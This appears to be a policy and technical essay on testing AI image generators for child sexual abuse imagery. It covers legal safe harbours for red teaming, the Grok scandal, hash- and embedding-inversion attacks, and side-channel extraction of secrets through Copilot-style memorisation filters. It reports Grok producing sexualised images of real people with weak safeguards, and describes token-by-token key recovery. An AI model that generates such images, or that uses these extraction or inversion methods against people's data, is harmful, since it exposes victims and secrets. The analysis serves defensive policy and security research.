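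Whether the fine-only penalty is weak compared with a ten-year offence depends on how ministers write the defence. If the defence covers only tests that comply with the conditions, an authorised tester who copied images for private use would lose it and face the ordinary offences. If it protects anyone with an authorisation, the same person might face only a fine. The first version would be much safer, with the fine reserved for failures such as late paperwork.

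As far as public documents show, ministers have not yet made the regulations or authorised anyone. The power came into force on 29 June 2026, and the Act names no testers. AISI expects the government to approve "a small number of organisations", including AI developers and charities. It says it will help the Home Office consult experts on the conditions, which should stop material from leaking, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing.

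The IWF (2025) expects to be among the designated bodies. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, says in the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that the IWF looks forward to contributing its expertise. It would be an obvious choice, since its staff already handle such images lawfully. But with 14 image assessors, it could not test every new model without taking people away from work on the blocking list. Until the regulations exist, a British developer who runs a test has only the older, less certain defences.

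### What EU law leaves to its members

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish people who intentionally produce or possess abuse imagery "without right". According to its preamble, this phrase allows countries to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes, and allows authorities to hold material for investigating crime. A safety test might count as scientific in one country but not in another, so a company with engineers in several countries needs to check the law in each.

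Germany's criminal code exempts possession that serves only state functions, tasks agreed with a competent public authority, or official or professional duties. The last exemption could be read to cover a safety engineer, but a company would take a considerable risk by relying on that reading, and an agreement with a public authority would be safer.

The directive has a limited parallel to *Anderegg*. Member states may choose not to punish a person who makes realistic images of children who do not exist and keeps them for private use, provided the person used no real abuse imagery and there is no risk of the images spreading. A company could not easily use this exception either, because it tests models for the public's benefit rather than for private use and often cannot say what was in their training data.

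In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement directive stating explicitly that an organisation acting in the public interest against child abuse does not act "without right" if national authorities have authorised it and it keeps to their conditions. Anyone acting on its behalf and under its responsibility would have the same protection. A hotline such as Poland's Dyżurnet would easily qualify. A commercial developer would probably qualify only if it tested on a hotline's behalf, and the hotline would then be responsible for the developer's conduct.

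### Pfefferkorn's case for a safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford policy fellow who co-wrote a July 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM, wants Congress to go beyond case-by-case permission and create a safe harbour, a law that would protect people from prosecution if they test models in a specified way. She told Mithani that tens of millions of people use the major companies' generators, so the public has an interest in making them as safe as possible. Offenders already probe these models without regard for the law, she said, while the law restricts the people who are supposed to find the weaknesses first.

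Pfefferkorn compares red teaming to computer security research. A researcher who looks for flaws in somebody else's system may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, and fear of prosecution once discouraged researchers from reporting what they found. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute people under the Act for good-faith security research. Pfefferkorn suggests the department could issue a similar "comfort letter" for red teaming.

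The comparison shows that prosecutors can distinguish a tester from a criminal by looking at conduct. Under the 2022 policy, researchers should avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security, and claiming to do research does not guarantee protection from prosecution. AI developers have a stronger case in one respect, because they may commit a crime by testing their own models, whereas security researchers can lawfully attack computers they own.

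The comparison with security research is weaker on harm. A security researcher can often demonstrate a flaw without taking anyone's data, but a successful red-team prompt creates the prohibited image. If the model has learned a real child's face, the test may produce a new abuse image of that child. For models built to imitate named victims, a method such as Gaussian probing is a much better way to confirm the model's purpose than generating pictures.

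Pfefferkorn prefers a statute to the alternatives because they are less durable or cover fewer people.

| Route | Whom it would protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Anyone who meets its conditions | Congress has to pass it |
| Justice Department letter | Testers, from federal prosecutors | The department can withdraw it |
| Executive order | Whoever the order covers | A president can revoke it |
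| Private agreement with the department | One company | It does not scale |

A new president can revoke executive orders, as President Trump did with President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. A report commissioned under one of those orders had called for more research on red teaming and noted the legal barriers to testing for CSAM. Pfefferkorn wants a short bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote.

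#### The Grok scandal

The argument became more urgent in January 2026. Users of the social network X had discovered that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. From a sample of 20,000 of Grok's pictures, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not show how many would meet a legal definition of CSAM. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and X restricted the feature over the following days.

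Pfefferkorn renewed her call for a safe harbour that month. The scandal shows that a large company can release a generator with very poor defences, and that the people in the photographs are harmed as the public discovers the failures. Lawful testing before release could have found those failures privately.

But the scandal is weak evidence that fear of prosecution was the cause. xAI could have asked consenting adults for clothed photographs of themselves and checked whether Grok would undress them. This test creates no CSAM, and a model that failed it would clearly have been unsafe to offer for pictures of children. A safe harbour would help a company that avoids testing because it fears prosecution, but it wouldn't stop a company that could have tested lawfully from releasing an unsafe product anyway.

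### Impostors

The most serious objection to a safe harbour is that an offender could pose as a safety worker. A suspect found with generated abuse images could claim they were test results, and prosecutors might have to disprove it. Nobody can say how often this would happen, but the exemption could be discredited if even a few offenders avoided conviction this way.

Pfefferkorn responds by proposing to limit immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. This would exclude self-appointed researchers, but it would need a further rule about which companies qualify, since anyone can register a company, download an open model and hire himself to test it. Congress could require testers to register before they start, work only on company systems and record every prompt. An offender with no records from before his arrest would then find it hard to claim that he had been testing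 a model.

The British system deals with impostors more directly, because a court needs only one document to settle whether a person had the Secretary of State's authorisation on the day of the test. Neither system can identify in advance every real employee who takes the job for access to the images. Conditions can reduce the temptation by requiring a classifier to score and delete the outputs automatically, so that few people see them. But the classifier will make mistakes, so someone must occasionally check its scores.

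On this point the British approach is better, but a developer with a model ready for release may have to wait for ministers to decide or release it untested. Congress could combine the two approaches by setting the conditions in a statute and requiring an agency to decide each application within a fixed time.

### Large companies and voluntary testing

Some people in Congress see a safe harbour as a favour to Big Tech, which they think should be punished rather than helped. Pfefferkorn has met this reaction on Capitol Hill and notes that it conflicts with the Trump administration's wish to free AI companies from regulation. She essentially answers that the public benefits, because a company that finds a weakness through lawful testing can repair it before a child's classmate exploits it. The safe harbour also need not protect a company that releases a dangerous model, since it can grant immunity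 for making test images without extending it to what users later make.

The objection is stronger against the details of a scheme than against the principle. Large companies can afford fees, secure systems and lawyers to handle an application. If Britain authorises only a few organisations, it may leave out university groups and start-ups, even though outsiders often find problems that a company's own staff miss or would rather not publicise. An employment rule like Pfefferkorn's also excludes outside critics unless a company chooses to hire them. Britain could reduce the problem by authorising a charity to test models for small developers.

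Child protection groups complain instead that governments ask too little of companies. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the testing defence but argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. A defence helps careful companies do more testing, but careless companies can ignore it because using it is optional. Even a company that tests could find a serious weakness and release the model anyway, unless the conditions of its authorisation prevented this.

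A government cannot sensibly require a test that remains a crime, so it has to permit testing before requiring it. In Britain, section 248 of the Act now gives ministers a way to take that second step. It lets them extend the duties in the Online Safety Act to AI services, including duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The Act requires a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless ministers have already put draft regulations before Parliament. Together, the powers to permit testing and extend these duties could produce a reasonable system in which large developers must test and can do so lawfully, but neither power obliges ministers to create it.

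Even if testing before release were compulsory, much misuse would remain possible. AISI acknowledges that checks on a base model cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people download and run themselves. Offenders can retrain those copies, so testing is much more valuable for a service such as Grok, whose owner can fix the only copy the public uses.

### The PROACTIV AI Data Act

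The US Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a more modest bill that Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced on 22 July 2025, deals with training data. It would give the standards institute NIST a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting abuse imagery in datasets that developers gather automatically from the web. NIST would develop the framework with NCMEC and other organisations it considers appropriate.

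Developers and data collectors who followed the framework would receive limited protection from lawsuits over their screening. The protection would not cover intentional misconduct, malice, recklessness or gross negligence, nor anyone who broke the federal law against using children to produce abuse imagery.

The bill would not legalise red teaming, because it protects only the detection, removal and reporting of abuse images, and a red team tries to create new ones. Its protection for screening bars any "cause of action", which lawyers ordinarily use to mean a civil claim, but does not mention criminal charges. A developer who found 50 abuse images in a training set would be safer from a lawsuit but would apparently still depend on the existing criminal defences, one of which covers at most two images.

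The bill might have helped Russo before he uploaded NudeNet, because a small developer could have learned from a published framework how to screen a collection and whom to call. It would not have stopped Google from closing his account. It also would not give him access to a custodian's list, and even the best instructions for matching are of little use without one.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the two senators introduced it. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if Congress passed it this month, NIST would have until late 2027 to publish the framework.

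## Whether fingerprints, embeddings and classifiers can be turned back into originals

Custodians share fingerprints with dozens of companies that could not lawfully collect the pictures themselves. This is safe only if a fingerprint is much less dangerous than the picture it was made from. If a thief could turn the fingerprints back into pictures, each company would have to guard its list as carefully as a custodian guards the originals.

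Holding the lists might also become illegal. US federal law covers stored data that software can convert into a prohibited picture, and a fully reversible fingerprint would arguably qualify.

### How much a fingerprint can hold

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has three numbers for each pixel, and each number takes 8 bits:

256 × 256 × 3 × 8 = 1,572,864 bits.

A PDQ fingerprint has 256 bits, so the picture has 6,144 times as many. Better software cannot recover what the fingerprint leaves out. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, study what an attacker can recover from a trained model, and their argument starts from a general rule that a reconstruction cannot contain more information about the original than the attacker obtained. For a fingerprint, the rule gives

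I(x; x̂) ≤ I(x; H(x)) ≤ 256 bits,

where x is the original, H(x) is its PDQ fingerprint and x̂ is the reconstruction. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. If the attacker knows nothing else about that particular picture, the rest of the reconstruction has to come from general knowledge of similar pictures.

Most attacks use an AI model trained on pictures paired with their fingerprints. Similar pictures get similar fingerprints, so the model can learn which fingerprints tend to go with long hair or a dark background. Cryptographic hashes don't have this pattern, so StopNCII's cryptographic hashes of videos resist this kind of attack better than its fingerprints of photographs.

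A reconstruction may get hair, face shape and pose right, because these affect the broad pattern of light and dark. The model also has to draw the eyes and mouth, and if the code doesn't determine them, it draws likely ones. Any colours in a reconstruction from PhotoDNA are also guesses, because PhotoDNA turns every picture grey before computing the code.

The ratio of 6,144 exaggerates the protection, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost the same and a few hundred bits can describe a recognisable blur. Singling out one person among eight billion takes only about 33 bits, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. A PDQ code has more than enough bits for that, but they describe the layout of the whole picture rather than the face.

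### Faces rebuilt from fingerprints

Microsoft's web page *Organizations, Businesses & Non-Profits* has described PhotoDNA codes as "not reversible". In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), Athalye challenged that claim by training a neural network to turn the codes into pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. The pictures showed rough body shapes and faces at about the quality of a thumbnail. A network trained only on celebrity portraits tended to produce faces whatever the original showed, while one trained on a large, mixed collection worked on many kinds of picture.

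Hawkes and colleagues extended the attack to four algorithms: PhotoDNA, PDQ, Apple's NeuralHash and aHash, a simple code based on average brightness. No one was previously known to have reconstructed pictures from PDQ or NeuralHash codes. The team trained Pix2Pix, a model that can turn a sketch into a realistic picture, on 1,000 celebrity portraits and their fingerprints. One part of the model generates a face from the fingerprint, another classifies pictures as generated or real, and training them against each other improves both. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card released in 2015. The researchers report that the reconstructed pictures show hair colour, hair length, face shape and some of the background. They have not published their code or trained models because others might misuse them.

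They measured success by computing a fingerprint of each reconstruction and comparing it with the original's. With aHash, the fingerprint of the best reconstruction from a PDQ code matched the original's on 96.88% of the bits. This is weak evidence of a close resemblance, because aHash records so little detail that two different portraits with a pale face on a dark background can easily match. PDQ is a stricter measure. The table converts the PDQ scores into the number of bits, out of 256, that differ between the two fingerprints.

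| Reconstructed from | Average difference (bits) | Smallest difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 99 | 70 |
| aHash | 108 | 72 |
| PDQ | 116 | 78 |
| NeuralHash | 120 | 84 |

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, made about 50 million comparisons between Flickr photographs and confirmed that unrelated pictures differ by 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 bits. The average reconstruction from a PDQ code was therefore only about 12 bits closer to the original than a random photograph would be. Even the best reconstruction, 78 bits from the original, was outside the 30-bit limit for a confident match.

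Some of those 12 bits may not come from the fingerprint. The Flickr photographs show all sorts of subjects, while the celebrity portraits all show a face, so two portraits of strangers may well agree on more than half their bits. Hawkes and colleagues do not report that comparison. They are also wrong to argue that a similarity of 50% means they have correctly reconstructed half of the image's features, because an unrelated photograph would get the same score.

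Still, the low scores are only partly reassuring, because the attack left much of the information in the PDQ code unused. If it had used all of it, it would have produced a picture with the same 256-bit code, and it fell far short of that. An attacker with more training pictures and a newer graphics card could probably do considerably better. But the code would still hold only 256 bits, so beyond a certain point a stronger image generator would only make the invented details more convincing.

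Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues ran similar experiments in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) and came to the opposite conclusion. They tried to reconstruct celebrity portraits, handwritten digits and a varied collection of photographs. Their main results use structural similarity, a measure on which identical pictures score 1.

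| Algorithm | Length of code (bits) | Score on celebrity portraits | Score on varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | 256 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Longer codes leaked more information. Portraits were easier to reconstruct than varied photographs because they are so alike that a model can guess much of the layout, but the team could not match the reconstructed faces to the right people. It could not meaningfully reconstruct the varied photographs, even after removing the colour. Madden and colleagues say that Athalye wrongly claimed success after testing only celebrity portraits, but Athalye had also used everyday scenes and pictures from Reddit.

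The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a successful reconstruction. Hawkes and colleagues count shared features such as hair, while Madden and colleagues ask whether the face identifies anyone. Neither team reports a formal recognition test, in which volunteers or face-recognition software would try to pick the original from a line-up. Failed attacks are also weak evidence of safety. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), a study of how much image-recognition networks reveal about identity, notes that the outcome depends on the attacker's image model and budget.

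Newer work has weakened the case for PhotoDNA's safety. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (2026), Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe a function that gives the same codes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test pictures. They used it to recover the rough shapes in a picture from its code, and their attacks run in seconds or minutes on a laptop. They solve for the picture mathematically, so the shapes are less likely to be guesses based on similar pictures. Some of these studies also find that people can alter pictures to escape detection, which is a separate weakness.

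### Flipping bits as a defence

Madden and colleagues propose flipping a random share of the bits in each fingerprint. Suppose each bit has a 10% chance of being wrong and the attacker does not know which ones are. Each bit then reveals at most

1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits,

so a PDQ code reveals at most about 136 bits instead of 256.

But flipping bits also makes matching worse. Flipping 10% of a PDQ code alters about 26 bits, so an identical copy of the picture would already be about 26 bits away from its own entry on the list. With a limit of 30, the picture could still match after only about five bits of ordinary change, for example from a service resizing it. An operator could raise the limit but would then get more false matches.

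The evidence that the defence works is also limited. On the varied photographs, flipping 10% of the bits did not change the published scores. Flipping 20% lowered the score for PhotoDNA from 0.41 to 0.26. For portraits, the team published only sample pictures, in which flipping 10% of the bits made the reconstructions look quite different from the originals.

Shortening the code is a simpler way to leak less information, but shorter codes are worse at telling pictures apart. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, computed NeuralHash codes for 202,599 celebrity photographs and found 24 that had the same code as a photograph of a visibly different face. An attacker who reversed one of those codes could not tell which face it came from.

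### Whether anyone could recognise the victim

The face fills much of the picture in the test portraits, but in an intimate photograph it may be small or missing. If it takes up a twentieth of the picture and the fingerprint spreads its bits evenly, the face's share of a PDQ code is about 13 bits, well short of the 33 needed to single out one person in the world. Its share of a PhotoDNA code is about 58 bits, which is enough in theory, although many of those bits would describe light and shade that do not distinguish one person from another. PDQ's smaller share is a reason to prefer it for lists that might leak, though StopNCII currently uses both.

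Somebody who knows the victim needs far less information to identify them. Choosing among 30 classmates takes about five bits, which a person's hair and build or a familiar bedroom might supply. Neither StopNCII nor Take It Down requires a name, so a stranger who stole the codes would not know whose they were. An acquaintance with access to a platform's list is therefore a more realistic threat to a victim's anonymity than a distant hacker. A convincing reconstruction could also harm somebody who was never in the photograph, because the model may generate a face that happens to resemble theirs.

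None of these experiments used abuse imagery, and most researchers could not lawfully run one that did. In Britain, a realistic reconstruction could count as a pseudo-photograph even though the model had invented most of the detail. Hawkes and colleagues expect the attack to work on whole bodies too, because image generators can draw them well, but they have not tested this. Athalye's reconstructions showed rough body shapes, so it is plausible that a pose would still be visible. A survivor might find such a picture very distressing even if nobody could identify the child in it.

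A custodian could test this properly by running the attack on a closed system and publishing only how often people or software recognised the child. Until somebody does, the best estimate is that a stolen list of PDQ codes would do much less harm than the stolen pictures. The list could still do some harm, so platforms should encrypt it and limit access, as they would for other sensitive personal data.

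### What the operators tell users

Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 to say that their results contradicted Take It Down's assurance that pictures "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values". They offered to share details of a more secure design, but had received no reply when they published their study. NCMEC was still giving the same assurance in July 2026, and Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ* made a similar claim in March 2026. Apple and Microsoft have engaged with Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, and Apple reproduced all their results, but those results concern mistaken matches. StopNCII's *FAQ*, by contrast, does not promise that its fingerprints cannot be reversed.

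Nobody can recover the exact photograph, so NCMEC's assurance is true in that sense. It is too strong if it also means that nobody can make a rough likeness, and a frightened teenager will probably read it that way. NCMEC could easily correct it by telling users that an expert with the code might be able to produce a blurry approximation of the picture.

Hawkes and colleagues suggest that people submit a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reason to think it soon will be. This advice still allows submission by someone facing blackmail, for whom the real photograph is a far greater danger than a stolen fingerprint. It is less convincing for people with a vaguer worry, most of whom would probably still be better off submitting the picture. To harm them, an attacker would have to get the list of fingerprints, train a suitable model and then recognise someone from a largely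 invented face. The researchers would prefer a private lookup system, which would spare users this choice by keeping unmatched fingerprints hidden from the platforms.

### Embeddings of faces, scenes and text

An embedding of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, takes up 24,576 bits. That is 96 times the size of a PDQ code and one sixty-fourth the size of the 256-by-256 picture.

The network's purpose matters even more than the size. A face-recognition network learns to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings, whatever the pose or lighting, so its embedding contains much more information about who the person is than about the particular photograph. *FaceLinkGen* (2026), which describes an attack on systems meant to protect faces, uses random noise to set the pose and expression because the embedding does not determine them. A thief could therefore reconstruct the right person in the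 wrong pose. An image reconstructed from a PDQ code is more likely to have the right pose but the wrong face, so the embedding is much more dangerous for a victim who wants to stay anonymous.

*FaceLinkGen* also tests its results as the fingerprint studies should have. It submits the generated faces and their originals to two commercial face-recognition services, at their strictest settings, to check whether each pair shows the same person.

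Splitting an embedding across different servers protects it only a little. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that recovered the general structure of a face from part of its embedding. The reconstructed pictures tended to have noticeable flaws when the attacker had less than 30% of the embedding, but even imperfect pictures could reveal sensitive information such as the person's gender and race. Police who store face embeddings to search for a child across a collection should guard the embeddings as closely as the photographs.

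There is less evidence about general-purpose embeddings, such as those developers use to find near-copies in training data. The networks that produce them are not trained specifically to tell people apart, so the embeddings probably reveal less about identity. But they hold far more detail than a fingerprint, so a company should not assume they are safe to share just because a PDQ code is fairly safe.

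The size of a text embedding does not protect the original message. A 50-word message has about 300 characters, or 2,400 bits at 8 bits each, and a 768-number embedding has about ten times that space. Whether an attacker can recover the message depends on how much of its wording the network preserves. A company that stores embeddings of threatening messages or weapons instructions should protect them like the text itself unless tests show that the wording is lost.

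### Trained classifiers and generators

A classifier's weights may retain traces of the training pictures even after its developer has deleted them. Suppose a classifier has 25 million weights of 32 bits each and its developer trained it on a million pictures. The weights have room for

25,000,000 × 32 / 1,000,000 = 800 bits per picture,

about three times the length of a PDQ code. Most of that space goes to general patterns. But 800 is an average, and a model can retain much more about a picture that appears many times in the training set.

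*Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that produces recognisable faces of celebrities from networks trained on their photographs. These networks turn each photograph into a short code and give all the photographs of one person nearly the same code. The attacker could submit pictures and read the resulting codes, but never saw the training photographs or their codes. The researchers estimated where each person's codes clustered, then used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce faces that fitted those clusters. With 64-bit codes, face-recognition software identified 79.6% of the faces as the intended celebrity. The figure fell to 22.8% when the researchers aimed at random codes instead of estimated clusters, so most of the success came from the way the network had grouped people.

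The attacker started with photographs of other people from the same collection. In a harder test, those photographs came from a different collection, and the software identified 56.0% of the faces.

This attack recovers a person's appearance, not a particular photograph, and it works because the network learned to tell individuals apart. An abuse detector, by contrast, usually sorts pictures into a few broad categories, and one category may contain thousands of children. An attacker who used a detector to guide an image generator would probably get a generic picture instead of the face of a real child in the training set. That picture could still be illegal, so developers have good reason to keep a detector's weights confidential, as Ernesto and colleagues do with their final layer.

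An image generator carries more risk, because its weights can produce pictures without a second model. The risk is greatest for an adaptor trained on a few pictures of one child. A 10-megabyte adaptor trained on 100 pictures has room for 800,000 bits per picture, about half the uncompressed size of a 256-by-256 image. Its maker also intended it to reproduce the child's likeness, so extracting that likeness requires no inversion attack. A custodian that holds such adaptors for testing should guard them as it guards originals.

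Developers of classifiers can limit what the weights reveal about each picture. The standard method, differentially private training, caps each picture's influence on every update to the weights and then adds random noise. Bourne and Allison calculate how much error an attacker must still make on average, even one who watches the whole training run and knows every other picture in the set. They express the result as a ratio:

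ρ = attacker's error / error of the best guess without access to the model.

A ratio of 1 means the attacker got no useful help from the model, and 0 means a perfect reconstruction. In one test on celebrity portraits, the method guaranteed a ratio of at least 0.51, measured in pixels. The classifier was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point lower than without the protection. The test used a privacy setting that specialists consider weak. A stronger one would raise the ratio but might reduce accuracy further. An abuse detector might also lose more accuracy than this classifier did, because its task is harder.

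The guarantee is an average, so an attacker may recover some pictures more accurately than the ratio implies. It also covers one picture at a time, while survivors need protection for all the pictures of them together. A training set drawn from a police collection could contain hundreds of pictures of the same child, and the noise might hide each picture but still let the model learn the child's face. Bourne and Allison leave guarantees for groups of records to future work. A developer could limit the number of pictures of each child in the training set, but somebody would first have to identify which pictures show the same child.

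## Whether a filter's answers reveal what it stores

Encryption can stop thieves from reading a filter's list, but the filter's responses can still reveal what is on it. Anyone who submits an item and sees it blocked learns that it is probably on the list. Finding out this way whether a particular item is in a dataset or on a list is called membership inference.

With images, the person asking must already have the picture and learns only whether the filter blocks it. Even that can matter. If a site blocks a man from posting his former partner's photograph, he may guess that she registered it with StopNCII and be angry with her for seeking help. Criminals can also use the answers to learn what investigators know. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fraudster who poses as an ordinary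 user to check which of his fake websites are on a blocklist.

Text filters can leak much more, because an attacker can use the answers to recover material he never had.

### How a memorisation filter works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A memorisation filter checks whether each proposed token, together with the ones just before it, forms a sequence that appears in the training data. If it does, the filter rejects the token and the model uses its next choice. Developers add these filters to protect private information and avoid copyright disputes.

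Searching the whole training set for every token would be far too slow, so the filter needs a compact index of short passages. A common choice is a Bloom filter, which is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a passage, software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and changes the bits at those positions to 1. To check a passage, the software computes its positions again and reads the bits there. If any of them is 0, the passage was never added, and if they are all 1, it probably was.

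Suppose the row has 20 bits and there are three hash functions. One passage sets bits 2, 9 and 14, and another sets bits 5, 9 and 17. A new passage with positions 2, 6 and 17 cannot be in the index, because bit 6 is still 0. A passage with positions 5, 14 and 17 is a false positive. Nobody added it, but it appears to be in the index because the first two passages together set all three bits.

For n passages, m bits and k hash functions, the false positive rate is about

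p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With 10 bits per passage and 7 hash functions, the false-positive rate is (1 − e^(−0.7))⁷ ≈ 0.008, or about 0.8%. An index of a billion passages would take 1.25 gigabytes, regardless of their length. The filter would wrongly reject about four tokens in a 500-token answer. That hardly matters in an essay, where the model can use another word, but in a program one changed token can stop the code from working. Doubling both the bits per passage and the number of hash functions would cut the rate to about 0.007%.

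Nobody can read the passages out of a Bloom filter, because it contains only bits. But anyone who can test passages against it can confirm a guess, and a more accurate filter makes that confirmation more reliable.

### Copilot's cutoff date and a thousand private keys

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed how much an outsider can learn from these filters. It started from the observation that if a filter blocks every passage in the training data, any passage the model does write cannot have been in that data.

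It is harder to show that a filter does store a passage, because a model may fail to write the passage only because other words were more likely. When users can turn the filter off, an attacker can compare the model's output with and without it. When the filter is always on, the attacker can prompt the model so that the passage is by far the most likely continuation. If the passage still does not appear, the filter is almost certainly the reason.

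The team tried this on GitHub Copilot, a widely used programming assistant with a filter that users could switch on or off. With the filter on, they tested whether Copilot would reproduce changes that programmers had made over the years to tqdm, a popular open-source project. It could reproduce every change made after October 2021, so none of those were in the filter's index. The team concluded that GitHub had last collected training data that month, which is also the cutoff for other OpenAI models of the time. The test dates only the index, so this conclusion assumes that GitHub built the index and the training set together. The attack succeeded even though GitHub had not published how its filter worked.

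The leak did little harm because the code was already public. To find out what would happen with secrets, Debenedetti and colleagues used OpenSSH private keys, long strings of characters that give access to other computers. They built a Bloom filter from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, and added 1,000 private keys to represent secrets that a real developer might have collected by accident. The models had never trained on these keys, so they could not have memorised them.

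Starting from the standard line that opens every such key file, the attack recovered about 90% of the keys.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 125 million | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 89.8% | 344,000 |

Larger models usually memorise more, but here a model more than 20 times the size revealed no more keys, because the filter was leaking them. At one query a second, 340,000 queries would take about four days, which is practical for an attacker unless the operator limits queries or notices thousands of odd requests. The experiment was a simulation, so it does not show that anyone has stolen a key from a commercial product in this way.

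### Why guessing one piece at a time is cheap

A safe has ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9. A burglar who learns only whether the whole combination is right may need 10 billion attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches the correct digit, he needs at most ten attempts per dial, or 100 in all. In general, a secret with L pieces and V possible values for each piece takes up to V^L guesses if an attacker can only test the whole secret, but at most V × L if he can confirm each piece separately.

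Because a memorisation filter checks each token as the model writes it, an attacker can recover stored text one token at a time. The attacker confirms the first unknown token, adds it to the known part, and moves on to the next.

Test errors make this harder. The test in the private-key experiment was more than 99.9% accurate, but each position had over 10,000 possible tokens, so an error rate of 0.1% would leave about ten wrong candidates per position. The team therefore tried the most common tokens first and abandoned any sequence that reached a dead end.

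Lists of image hashes are safer in this respect. With a cryptographic hash, an almost perfect copy gets the same "no" as a random picture, so an attacker cannot build up the image piece by piece. A fingerprint does match near-copies, but an attacker then needs something close to the picture to begin with. (Reconstructing a picture from a stolen fingerprint is a separate danger.)

Differentially private training does not stop the leak, because its noise goes into the model's weights, while the filter checks the stored passages directly.

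The same problem affects filters that store users' own material. Some proposed defences record every image that users submit to a model, so that they can recognise an attacker who sends many similar ones. Debenedetti and colleagues tested one such defence with 2,000 images, half of which simulated users had already submitted. They submitted each image themselves and used whether the system rejected it to tell if it had been submitted before. They were right about all 2,000.

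Operators can reduce the leak by limiting queries, or by keeping secrets out of the training data so that the index never contains them. Private keys are easy to remove because they all start with the same kind of header. GitHub has since let Copilot users choose to see where matching public code comes from instead of having the suggestion blocked. This is sensible for public code, but a filter that protects private records cannot show users the match.

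### Looking something up without revealing it

The main defense against these leaks is private lookup, which uses cryptography to check an item against a list without either side learning more than the agreed result. Google's *Private Set Membership* describes one version, in which Google hashes every item on its list with a secret key. A user's device disguises, or "blinds", its own item with a different secret before sending it, so Google can process the item without seeing it.

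As an example with small numbers, suppose software turns the user's item into 4, the device's secret is 5, and the server's secret is 3. After each step, both sides keep only the remainder from dividing by 23.

1. The device raises 4 to the power of 5, which gives 1,024, and sends the remainder, 12.
2. The server raises 12 to the power of 3, which gives 1,728, and returns the remainder, 3.
3. The device removes its own secret by raising 3 to the power of 9, which gives 19,683 and a remainder of 18. (The power 9 undoes the power 5 because, in this arithmetic, the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps, and 5 × 9 is one more than a multiple of 11.)

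Applying the server's secret directly to the original number gives the same result, since 4³ = 64 also leaves 18. The device can now check whether 18 appears among the server's hashed entries. The server received only 12, which could have come from many different items, and the device never learned the server's secret. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards.

The main drawback of a fully private check is computing time. Thomas and colleagues explain that when a single server holds the list, the check has to process every entry, because skipping some would reveal which ones the user's item could not match. Many systems save time by sorting the list into buckets by the first few bits of each hash and searching only one bucket, but the user then has to reveal those bits of their item's hash. If an operator divided the Internet Watch Foundation's 3.2 million codes into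 4,096 buckets, each search would cover about 780 codes, but the server would learn the first 12 bits of every upload's hash.

Private lookup is also best suited to testing whether two codes are identical, but matching fingerprints requires counting how many bits differ. In *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, Kulshrestha and Mayer studied how to match fingerprints privately in encrypted messaging, where the service cannot see what users send.

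Someone still has to receive the result, and that person can use it to test guesses about what the filter stores. Apple planned to hide the result from the user. SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, lets the customer see it but limits the number of checks.

### Apple's plan for iCloud photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known abuse images among photographs that users uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The plan used private set intersection, in which two parties who each hold a set find the items they have in common and learn nothing else about the other's set. Apple (2021) describes the steps:

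1. Child-safety organisations supply fingerprints of abuse images. Apple keeps only those submitted by at least two organisations under different governments.
2. Apple encrypts the list and includes it in the operating system, so every device gets the same copy.
3. When a user uploads a photograph to iCloud, the device computes its fingerprint and creates an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains a low-resolution copy of the picture. The device cannot tell whether the photograph matched.
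4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers for matching photographs only after the account passes a threshold, initially set at 30 matches.
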